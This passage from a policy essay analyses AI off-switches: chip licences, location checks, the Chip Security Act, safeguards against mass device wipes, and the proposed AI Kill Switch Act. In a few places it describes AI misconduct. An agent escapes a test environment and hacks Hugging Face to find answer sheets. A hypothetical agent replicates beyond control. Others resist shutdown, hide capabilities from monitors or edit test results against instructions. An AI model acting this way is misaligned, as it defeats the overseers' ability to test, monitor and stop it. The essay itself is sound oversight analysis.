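But unlike an iPhone's security, an AI chip's off-switch would have to withstand an owner with a well-equipped laboratory and thousands of identical chips to practise on. CNAS thought that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still rates built-in off-switches as plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that, once firms had a design, it would take roughly another four years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones.

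In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a sturdier design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks its own licence and controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but no update could add them to chips that Nvidia has already sold.

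Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle, which works only where the owner lets inspectors in.

### What the licences are meant to do

Supporters mostly want licences to enforce export rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China. Licences would stop a stolen chip from working within weeks, but a smuggled chip might keep working because a front company could go on requesting licences and lying about where the chip was. Somebody would have to check its location, by inspection or other means. CNAS also hoped that licences would allow more trade, since the US could sell chips to a country and later cut off only the buyers who broke the terms.

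Governments could also use licences to enforce a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them a "pause button". Each chip would have a budget of computation, and a central authority would decide whether to extend it.

The third purpose is to stop dangerous training. If a developer found that some method produced an AI system it couldn't control, regulators could stop renewing licences until they understood the problem. Companies that expected this might stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that a chip should prove it has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

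### The licence system as a target

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe chip licences as one way to enforce AI rules but warn against using them lightly. Attackers, or even an AI system pursuing its own goals, could use the mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure, and a government could abuse it too. They cite Anderson and Fuloria's paper on electricity meters, which gave much the same warning.

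An attacker could disable the chips in Petrie's 2025 design without sending a false command, by destroying every copy of the private keys. The public keys are part of the circuit and can't be changed, so the chips would stop for good once their last licences ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the private keys in several places.

Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms "highly speculative" and would consider them only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They would also exclude consumer devices. That would exempt nearly all chips, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data centre AI chips. But a great many people use services that run on those few chips.

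More recent proposals try to limit what the licence issuer can see or do. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip's request is a set of random numbers, and the issuer doesn't have to learn what the chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a separate processor on the device that could prove specific claims about how the chip has been used, such as that a training run stayed under an agreed limit. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or mistake would affect fewer of them.

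Other proposals would have several governments sign each licence. This can backfire if licences expire, because when every government has to sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the power to disable chips.

### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

In late July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator said it had information about a backdoor and demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator has published no proof, and Nvidia denies the allegation. It isn't surprising that Chinese officials asked, since American researchers had openly proposed remote locks for exported chips and members of Congress had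 introduced a bill on tracking them that May.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on August 5 with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some US car lenders already do something close to this, though Reber presumably meant the comparison to sound absurd.

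Reber also compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that it could listen in. The next year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access, and the plan was soon abandoned. Reber is right that both schemes depend on a store of keys that attackers would want to steal. But an operating licence doesn't let anyone read the owner's data. And because the flaw Blaze found let users escape control, the same flaw in a chip licence would help smugglers but not someone trying to shut down a hospital.

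Some people had pointed to phone locks as a model for chips. Reber answered that phone locks are optional and controlled by the user. This is a fair distinction, but Nvidia has since moved towards requiring some customers to use its monitoring software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which customers can use to monitor their chips across data centres and which could show what country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The software is for locating chips, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it can disable them.

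### Finding a chip is not the same as stopping it

People on both sides of the argument tend to run these two things together.

| | Location check | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| What it determines | Roughly where the chip is | Whether the chip may run |
| If the check fails | Somebody investigates | The chip slows or stops |
| Cost of a mistake | An unnecessary inspection | Lost service for everyone who relies on the chip |
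| Ansari's rating | Near-term, if done in software | Needs research; politically speculative |

The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with its own key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. If someone has moved the chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, a server in Singapore can't get a reply in less than 30 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million in total over several years.

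A quick response is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The uncertainty hardly matters if the next step is a phone call or a visit. It matters a great deal under "region locking", a proposal to disable any chip whose location nobody can verify, because the location check then becomes an off-switch. In 2024, a similar check disabled Deye solar inverters that people had bought through unauthorized channels.

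### The Chip Security Act

The bill Congress has been considering concerns the location of chips. Its lead sponsors, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster in the House and Tom Cotton in the Senate, introduced it in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. An early version would also have required the government to study whether chips needed further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out. Nvidia therefore had some reason for its alarm in 2025.

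The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism can be a timed message or an ordinary audit, in which somebody visits the data centre and counts the chips. Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, because if owners know when the inspectors are coming, they can arrange to have the right number of chips there that day.

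CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars people from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own staff told him otherwise. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

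By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed, Faisal reports. The same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. CNAS had hoped that controls built into chips would make broad export bans less necessary, but Congress seems about to adopt both location checks and a ban.

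### Who signs, and what happens if nobody does

Petrie's licences each cover one chip, so a regulator could stop a single stolen chip and leave the rest of the data centre running. But one lost signing key, or one decision not to sign, could stop every chip that depends on that key. The June 2026 order spared Anthropic's older models, but a lapsed chip licence would stop every model on the hardware, along with any weather forecast or medical analysis running there, because the chip counts cycles regardless of their purpose.

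Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the things that contain Nvidia chips. Licences would probably not affect most of these, since CNAS proposes them mainly for data centre chips. But a hospital may send its scans to a cloud service that runs on data centre chips. The hospital would have no licence of its own to renew, and might not learn that the service depended on one until the service stopped.

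Petrie's 2025 paper is unusual in discussing failed renewals. It suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore a broken connection, use a satellite link or carry the licences in on a storage device. A power cut would be harder to handle. In this design the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences for all its chips before it could do any work, perhaps while its network was still down. His 2024 design handles power cuts better because a chip can keep spare licences in its memory.

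Longer licences would protect the hospital, but they would also delay any deliberate shutdown. If chips hold two weeks' worth of licences, users have up to two weeks to fix a failed renewal, but a thief can also use a stolen chip for that long. This delay is fine for export enforcement, because two weeks of use wouldn't make smuggling a chip worthwhile. It may also be acceptable for stopping a training run that takes months. But a shutdown that could take two weeks is useless against an AI system that is already doing damage, and somebody would have to cut the power or the network instead.

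CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences. Petrie argued in 2024 that the manufacturer shouldn't decide, because fear of bad publicity might make it hesitate to refuse a customer. For Nvidia's chips, the obvious regulator is the US Commerce Department. In June 2026 the department had to send Anthropic a letter, which a customer could challenge in court, but with chip licences it could cut off a foreign data centre by doing nothing.

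Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) predicted that even close allies would dislike an American off-switch, and noted that American officials were themselves worried about China disabling cars and port cranes. The prediction has looked more credible since the June order. Buyers who fear an American switch also have a reason to buy chips elsewhere, and a licence can't control chips that work without one.

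CNAS suggested starting with exports to places where smuggling is likely, and the case for licences is strongest there. Those buyers might otherwise get no chips, and they can decide whether to build anything vital on hardware that might stop working. Extending licences to every data centre would put far more hospitals and utilities at risk to catch the same smugglers.

The chip also doesn't have to stop completely when a licence lapses. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which it would drop to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a scan analysis that normally takes 30 seconds would take 50 minutes, which is too slow for a stroke patient but might do for a routine check. Cutting only the fast links between chips might be better, because the largest training runs need them and a hospital's scan analysis mostly doesn't. But developers are getting better at training models over ordinary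 internet connections, so this may not stop a determined developer for long.

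## How can an off-switch be secured against theft, misuse and accident?

Petrie's separate keys and spare licences are there in case somebody steals a signing key or a renewal fails to arrive. Off-switches on laptops, cars and hosted AI models need similar protection. With all of these switches, most defences against stopping a system that should keep running also make the switch more likely to fail when it is needed.

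### What Microsoft and CISA advised after the Stryker attack

Intruders erased Stryker's computers through the company's own device management system. Within days, Microsoft (2026) published advice for companies that use Intune. On March 18 CISA urged organisations to follow that advice and said the same principles apply to device management software from other vendors.

Microsoft's first recommendation was to limit what each administrator can do. Intune lets a company restrict both the commands an administrator may send and the devices that will accept them, so that someone in an Irish office can't erase a laptop in Michigan. Powerful roles can also be temporary. An administrator requests the role for a particular job and loses it after a set time, so a thief who steals the login while the role is inactive gets an account with few powers. The company has to do a lot of tedious work listing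 who needs which powers, and administrators have to wait when they need an unusual command.

Administrators should also sign in with a method that a fake login page can't capture, such as a physical security key. Perez (2026), who has investigated break-ins, writes in *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* that administrators often run Intune from the same account and laptop they use for email, including the phishing messages they receive.

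The third recommendation was multi-party approval, so that no administrator can erase devices alone. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had described the feature a year earlier, and a Microsoft employee mentioned in December 2025 that it now covered erase commands. Perez says that most of the organisations he assesses haven't turned it on. Published accounts of the attack don't establish whether Stryker had turned it on.

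Neither Microsoft nor CISA recommended limiting how many devices an administrator can erase in an hour, although the attack's scale made it so damaging.

### Requiring several people to agree

In Intune, an administrator who wants to erase a device submits a request with a reason. A second administrator, from a group the company has chosen, approves or rejects it. If it is approved, the first administrator has to go back and click "Complete". Intune doesn't notify approvers of requests, which expire after three days without action, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, so anyone in a hurry has to contact an approver directly. CISA lists delay as one drawback of the arrangement and warns that a company may also put the wrong people in the approving group.

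More generally, a rule can require any *k* out of *n* switch holders to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five holders. At a given moment, each has a 5% chance that an attacker controls their credentials and a 10% chance of being unavailable, perhaps asleep or on a plane. Assume for now that what happens to each holder is independent of what happens to the others.

If the switch needs three of its five holders to agree, an attacker has to control at least three. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance of controlling exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances of controlling four or five brings the total to about 0.12%. A justified stop fails if at least three holders are unavailable. The chance that exactly three are unavailable is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and the total is about 0.86%. With a single holder, the risk of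 an attacker gaining control would be 5%, and the risk of a justified stop failing would be 10%.

The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that one event captures every holder at once.

| Holders who must agree | Wrongful activation | Failure to act | Wrongful activation with the shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4.2% |
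| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 2.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 2.0% |

If the shared event is left out, requiring three of five holders to sign makes both wrongful activation and failure when needed less likely than relying on a single holder. Including the event raises the risk of wrongful activation from 0.12% to 2.1%, and requiring more signatures barely lowers it. Going from three signatures to four would cut that risk by about a tenth of a percentage point and make the switch nine times as likely to fail when needed.

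The shared event might be a break-in at a company that manages all five accounts, or coercion by a government if all five people live in the same country. Holders can also become unavailable together. A 2% chance of a network failure that cuts off all five would raise the risk of failing to act under the three-of-five rule from 0.86% to 2.8%. Finding holders with different employers, locations and ways of signing in therefore helps more than adding a sixth from the same office.

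Intune's rule requires approval from a second account, but one person may control several accounts. Reinhard (2026) writes in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* that a second approval gives no protection against a compromised top-level administrator. One source says the Stryker intruders had an account at that level, so claims that this feature would have stopped them, including Reinhard's, are too confident.

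A stronger design enforces the rule with cryptography. Each of the five holders keeps a share of a signing key, and it takes at least three shares to produce a valid signature. The device checks the signature itself, so nobody can weaken the rule by changing a setting in an administrator's console. But if three holders lose their shares, the other two can't operate the switch, and replacing the key on every device may be a large job.

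### Limiting how fast and how far a command can go

The Stryker intruders reportedly erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. A cap of 500 devices an hour would have limited them to 1,500 in that time. The cap would also have applied to Stryker, so if the company had ever had a good reason to erase all 80,000, it would have needed 160 hours, almost a week.

One device management product, Workspace ONE, already has a safeguard of this kind. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) gives the example of a threshold of ten devices in 20 minutes. Once administrators exceed it, further erasures wait until somebody checks the log and accepts or rejects them. An intruder who knew the threshold could stay within it, but at ten devices every 20 minutes, erasing 80,000 would take 111 days.

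The brake doesn't help if an intruder can turn it off. WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, a blog post that favours Omnissa's product, recommends an immediate alert whenever anyone turns it off. Requiring someone other than the sender to release held commands would be safer still, because an intruder using an administrator's account could otherwise release his own.

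A sensible limit depends on how much harm the command can do. In an older manual for Workspace ONE, VMware told administrators they could allow large batches of a harmless command that asks devices to report in, but should be much more careful with erasures. The limit should also depend on how often the command is normally used. The former employee in Texas disabled only about 20 cars a day, so a cap of 500 an hour wouldn't have slowed him. A dealership with 1,100 customers might have set its cap at five a day. No cap would have caught USASF's 7,500 wrongful disablements, because they accumulated over years.

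Giving each group of devices its own key limits how many devices a thief can disable with one stolen key, rather than how quickly. Suppose a company divides 80,000 devices into 20 groups of 4,000, each with its own key, and there is a 5% chance that a thief steals any given key. If the thefts are independent, the company has a 64% chance of losing at least one group but practically no chance of losing them all. If it used a single key for all 80,000 devices, it would have a 5% chance of losing every one.

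The expected loss is 4,000 devices either way, but splitting the keys is worthwhile because damage grows faster than the number of devices lost. A company that loses a twentieth of its laptops can usually keep working, and the other staff can help with repairs. The benefit disappears if one senior administrator can give himself access to every group.

Approvals and speed limits work better together than separately. One administrator might be allowed ten erasures in 20 minutes, two administrators 500 an hour, and three out of five designated holders an unlimited number. Under this rule, a thief with one stolen login could do little damage, and a company with a real emergency wouldn't have to wait a week.

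### Milder steps, warnings and records

When an employee loses a laptop, the company could lock it at once and erase it a day later. The delay leaves time to find the laptop, but it also gives a capable thief a day to work on it. In the same Microsoft discussion in December 2025, an administrator complained that they could not revoke an accidental erase command sent to an offline device, which takes effect when the device reconnects. Giving commands an expiry date would help. It would also help with cars, since a borrower might pay while a lender's disable command is still in the queue.

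A less obvious drawback of a graded response is that people may take less care over the mild steps. By the court's estimates, USASF's wrongful warnings caused more than five times as much total harm as its wrongful disablements. Each warning was a minor nuisance, but the company sent far more of them.

Advance notice gives people a chance to correct an error or make other arrangements before they lose access. It suits late payments and the planned retirement of an AI model, but not stolen phones or hacking, because the thief or hacker would get the notice too. Even then, a user cut off by mistake can get an explanation when the stop happens, along with the switch holder's name and contact details.

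A log can show who ordered a wrongful stop, though it won't prevent one. Intune records requests and approvals, and Omnissa's log includes the reason for each erasure. An intruder with enough access may try to alter such records, and the Stryker intruders used a malicious file to hide their activity.

A tamper-evident log makes it harder to secretly alter the record of an off-switch's use. Each entry includes a short code computed from the whole previous entry, including the code stored there. If somebody changes an old entry, the code computed from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recompute every code from that point on, so the company should regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor, who can later compare it with the log.

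Somebody also has to read the log, and it needs its own protection because a list of disabled cars reveals who is in debt. The log should include the evidence for each decision. A record that an employee disabled a car at 9:14 doesn't help a borrower much unless it also shows what the lender believed about the account at that time.

### CrowdStrike's accidental off-switch

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers. Its Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts, but it also means a serious fault can crash the whole computer.

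CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. One of that day's files required Falcon to compare 21 pieces of information, but part of the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because the 21st field had accepted any value in every earlier test and release, so the software had never had to read it. The program that checked files before release was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

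CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices crashed. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. The number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike took until July 29 to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

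CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once. It now tries new files on a small group first, then on larger ones, pausing each time to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. The drawback is that the computers updated last stay exposed to a new attack for longer, which matters for a product meant to respond quickly.

CrowdStrike did not mean to turn any machines off, but any channel that lets a company change millions of machines at once also lets it stop them, so it needs the same precautions as a deliberate off-switch. The staged approach would also suit deliberate stops. A company that wants to lock 10,000 devices can lock 50 first and check that they are the right ones.

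### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

How safe it is to stop a car depends on where it stops and how many others stop with it, as two outages showed.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

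Mobile networks had also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and tow trucks spent hours removing stranded Waymos. In an earthquake or a fire, stalled cars could block ambulances.

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the road in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for almost two hours. The doors opened, but people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. No injuries were reported, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis. China later suspended new permits for driverless vehicles.

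Police blamed a system failure. Baidu hadn't commented on the cause by late April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a loss of contact or a software fault triggered a "safe stop" whose designers hadn't allowed for so many cars using it at once.

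Stopping may well be the safest response when a single car loses contact, but a hundred cars stopping in the same city create a hazard. Zhu said a car that loses contact should pull over to the roadside, which it must be able to do without help. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger's car, stuck on an elevated ring road, left the main carriageway only after staff answered its emergency button. Half an hour into the stop, he had received an automated message citing a "network issue", and customer service didn't answer his calls.

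Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively, presumably with fewer requests for confirmation. That makes a mass stop less likely, but people will also check fewer of the difficult decisions.

Stopping an AI agent abruptly can also cause harm. An agent that loses its access halfway through moving a company's records to a new database could leave two incomplete copies. A safer stop would let it finish or undo the current step and record what it had done before halting. The agent would keep running for a few more seconds or minutes, which is fine if the reason for the stop is a billing error but a bad idea if the agent itself is the danger.

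### Practising the return

A company that has never tried to restore its systems doesn't know how long a mistaken stop would last. Testing the restoration on a few dozen machines gives a rough estimate. If a technician needs half an hour for each erased laptop, 80,000 laptops need 40,000 hours of work, or ten weeks for a hundred technicians working 40 hours a week. A manager who sees that figure may decide to pay for a faster method. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reported that by late 2025 Microsoft was previewing a way to repair Windows computers remotely in bulk.

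The people doing the restoring also need working equipment. Perez recommends keeping at least two secure computers for administration in different places, preferably with one outside the device management system so that a mass erasure can't reach it. Emergency passwords should be kept offline, somewhere physically secure. The spare computers and emergency passwords are also a risk, because anyone who steals them gets an administrator's powers and may avoid the checks on ordinary accounts.

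Restoring a whole service at once can cause a second failure. Waymo returned its cars in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A supplier restarting a popular AI model would have a similar reason to restore customers' access gradually, perhaps starting with hospitals.

### A quick pause and a slower shutdown

An AI emergency could make both kinds of failure worse. If an agent escaped its operator's control and started more than 500 copies of itself an hour on other computers, shutdowns capped at 500 an hour would never catch up. Waiting for a third signature may be just as bad. But if somebody faked the emergency, a fast switch with no cap could cut off hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

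One compromise is to make a short pause easier to trigger than a long stop. Any two of five holders could suspend a hosted model for an hour. Three would have to agree to extend the pause to a day, and a longer stop would need wider approval. Under the numbers used earlier, and assuming no single event affects several holders at once, the two-holder pause would fail in only 0.05% of the cases where it was needed. Its risk of wrongful activation is 2.3%, which is too high for an indefinite shutdown but may be tolerable for an hour's pause. Microsoft similarly suggests an emergency route for Intune that lets an administrator act first but requires a review afterwards.

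The compromise depends on the pause being reversible. For a hosted model it usually is, at least technically, since the supplier only has to start accepting requests again. But a doctor who needed an answer during that hour can't get the time back, and an order's effects can continue even if the order is ended promptly. CrowdStrike's customers were still repairing computers days after it withdrew the faulty file.

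Another question is what happens when the hour runs out. If the pause lapses automatically before the holders have reached each other, a dangerous model starts up again. If it continues automatically, two holders can in effect order a permanent stop. A middle course is to restore only part of the service, such as ordinary conversations but not agents, until three holders have made a decision. The rules also need to prevent the same two holders from ordering a new pause every hour.

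This arrangement works fairly well for a hosted model if the supplier notices a problem early. It is much less effective against an agent that already has copies elsewhere, because pausing the original service doesn't stop the copies. Stopping them would take the broader measures that Feldgoise and colleagues describe, some of which, such as cutting the power to a data centre, are hard to keep short or harmless.

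### When a hosted model disappears

Better safeguards at the supplier won't prevent every outage, so customers need their own. McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations should have a plan for a shutdown, while members of the US Congress are proposing several laws on the subject.

A hospital would first have to find out where it uses the model. Even if it has no contract with an AI company, the software that transcribes its doctors' notes may send every recording to one. The hospital would have to ask each vendor whether its product uses the model, and what the product does when the model doesn't respond.

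The hospital next has to work out how long each task can wait. Discharge letters can probably wait until tomorrow. If a model sorts brain scans so that radiologists see likely strokes first, the hospital needs another method within minutes, even if that only means a doctor glancing through the queue. Staff have to practise the other method from time to time, because a paper procedure that nobody has used for three years is unlikely to work well.

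A second supplier helps if the two are independent. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down only 0.01% of the time. A 0.5% chance of one event that stops both, such as a failure at a cloud company they share, raises that figure to 0.51%. Two American suppliers also share a government, which matters to a hospital in Paris because the June 2026 order covered foreign users as a class.

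The replacement will make different mistakes from the original, so the hospital should test it on its own cases beforehand. Some products may switch to another model automatically, as Fable does when its safeguards block a request. That keeps the service running, but doctors should be able to see when an answer comes from a different model.

For essential work, the hospital could also keep a model with published weights on its own computers, as a reserve that no supplier can switch off. It may be less capable than the best hosted model, and somebody has to maintain the hardware. The hospital must also watch for reports of dangerous faults in the model and act on them.

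Finally, the hospital should keep its own copies of whatever it would need to carry on, including its instructions to the model, its documents and the model's past answers, because losing access to the model may also mean losing the account that holds them. It should also keep a record, outside the supplier's system, of each action an agent completes. If an agent stops working while ordering tomorrow's medicines, the pharmacist needs to know which orders it has already placed.

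## Who should be allowed to order an AI shutdown, and under what rules?

When the US government wanted to take Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, it had no law made for that purpose and used export controls. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a law in the House, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the agency that advised companies after the Stryker attack.

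In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it runs such a system or a product that contains one, offers the system to others (for instance as a hosted service), and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

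Both thresholds could leave out models they should cover. If cloud prices halved, a model that took $150 million worth of computing would cost $75 million and might no longer be covered, though it would be just as dangerous. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, and the text doesn't make clear whether "such technology" means one model or all of a company's large models. If it means one model, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 in June 2026, because a model released that month earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of them, Anthropic's revenue from its earlier models would easily have been enough. CISA could settle this when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

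Under the bill, a company that keeps a model entirely to itself would have no duties for it, however capable the model is. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an interview posted by his office that the bill as it stands also wouldn't affect models with published weights, described there as "a difficult problem". The developer of such a model couldn't obey an order to shut down every downloaded copy.

### What counts as an incident

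The secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
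- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. The fourth is very broad. One of its examples is a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context", which the bill doesn't define. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent not to edit test results, and the agent edits one anyway to finish a task. That might qualify even if a nurse corrects the entry a minute later.

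The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so one altered test result wouldn't justify shutting down a model for everybody. But the secretary first decides what is proportionate, and the model may be offline for a long time before a court reviews that decision.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the government can give orders only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the phrase "credible risk" appears only in a passage about the measures that companies should have ready. If CISA had strong evidence that a model was about to help somebody attack the power grid, the secretary would have to wait for an incident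 or find another law.

Allowing a full shutdown based on a prediction alone would also be risky, because the government could then repeat the June suspension on equally disputed evidence. A compromise would allow mild measures, such as disabling one capability, for a credible risk, and a full shutdown only after an incident has occurred.

### Would the bill have applied in the summer of 2026?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and presents the bill as the remedy. But the jailbreak of Fable 5 probably would not have met the bill's own trigger.

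Nobody died, there was no $100 million loss, and no one has reported that Fable hid anything or resisted shutdown. David Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model also does little to support the government's case, since a request without legal force is hardly a "lawful instruction". The government's best argument would be the loss-of-control clause. A jailbroken model does disobey its developer, finding software flaws is arguably a high-stakes context, and the clause doesn't require the unintended goal to be the model's own, so it could be the user's.

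But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses, which is probably what Amazon's researchers did. The answer would be different if a criminal had used the same technique on a real target.

The bill also leaves export controls as they are. The commerce secretary could avoid the bill's conditions by sending another letter like the one in June. If Congress wants those conditions to matter, it has to bar the government from using export rules to suspend the general public's access to a hosted model.

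The other event was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that an agent built from its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The agent was looking for the test's answer sheets, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. One of the models had not yet been released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

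The exclusion for testing might also cover this case, because the agent was taking a structured test when it escaped. CISA could argue that it no longer counted as a test once the agent left the controlled environment. That argument works for red-teaming, which the bill defines, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing." The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters may not have considered that an agent could escape during a test. An easy fix would be to end the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

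### From the order to the appeal

Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Neither has to agree, so the rule doesn't require multi-party approval. Requiring at least one of them to sign the order would take little extra time, since the secretary must consult both anyway.

Suppose the secretary sends an order at noon on a Monday. Under the House bill, the following happens:

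1. As soon as practicable, the company carries out the order, preserves the model weights and the records of what the model was doing, and notifies users and operators. It then confirms to the secretary that it has complied, and CISA checks.
2. By noon on Wednesday, the company may ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
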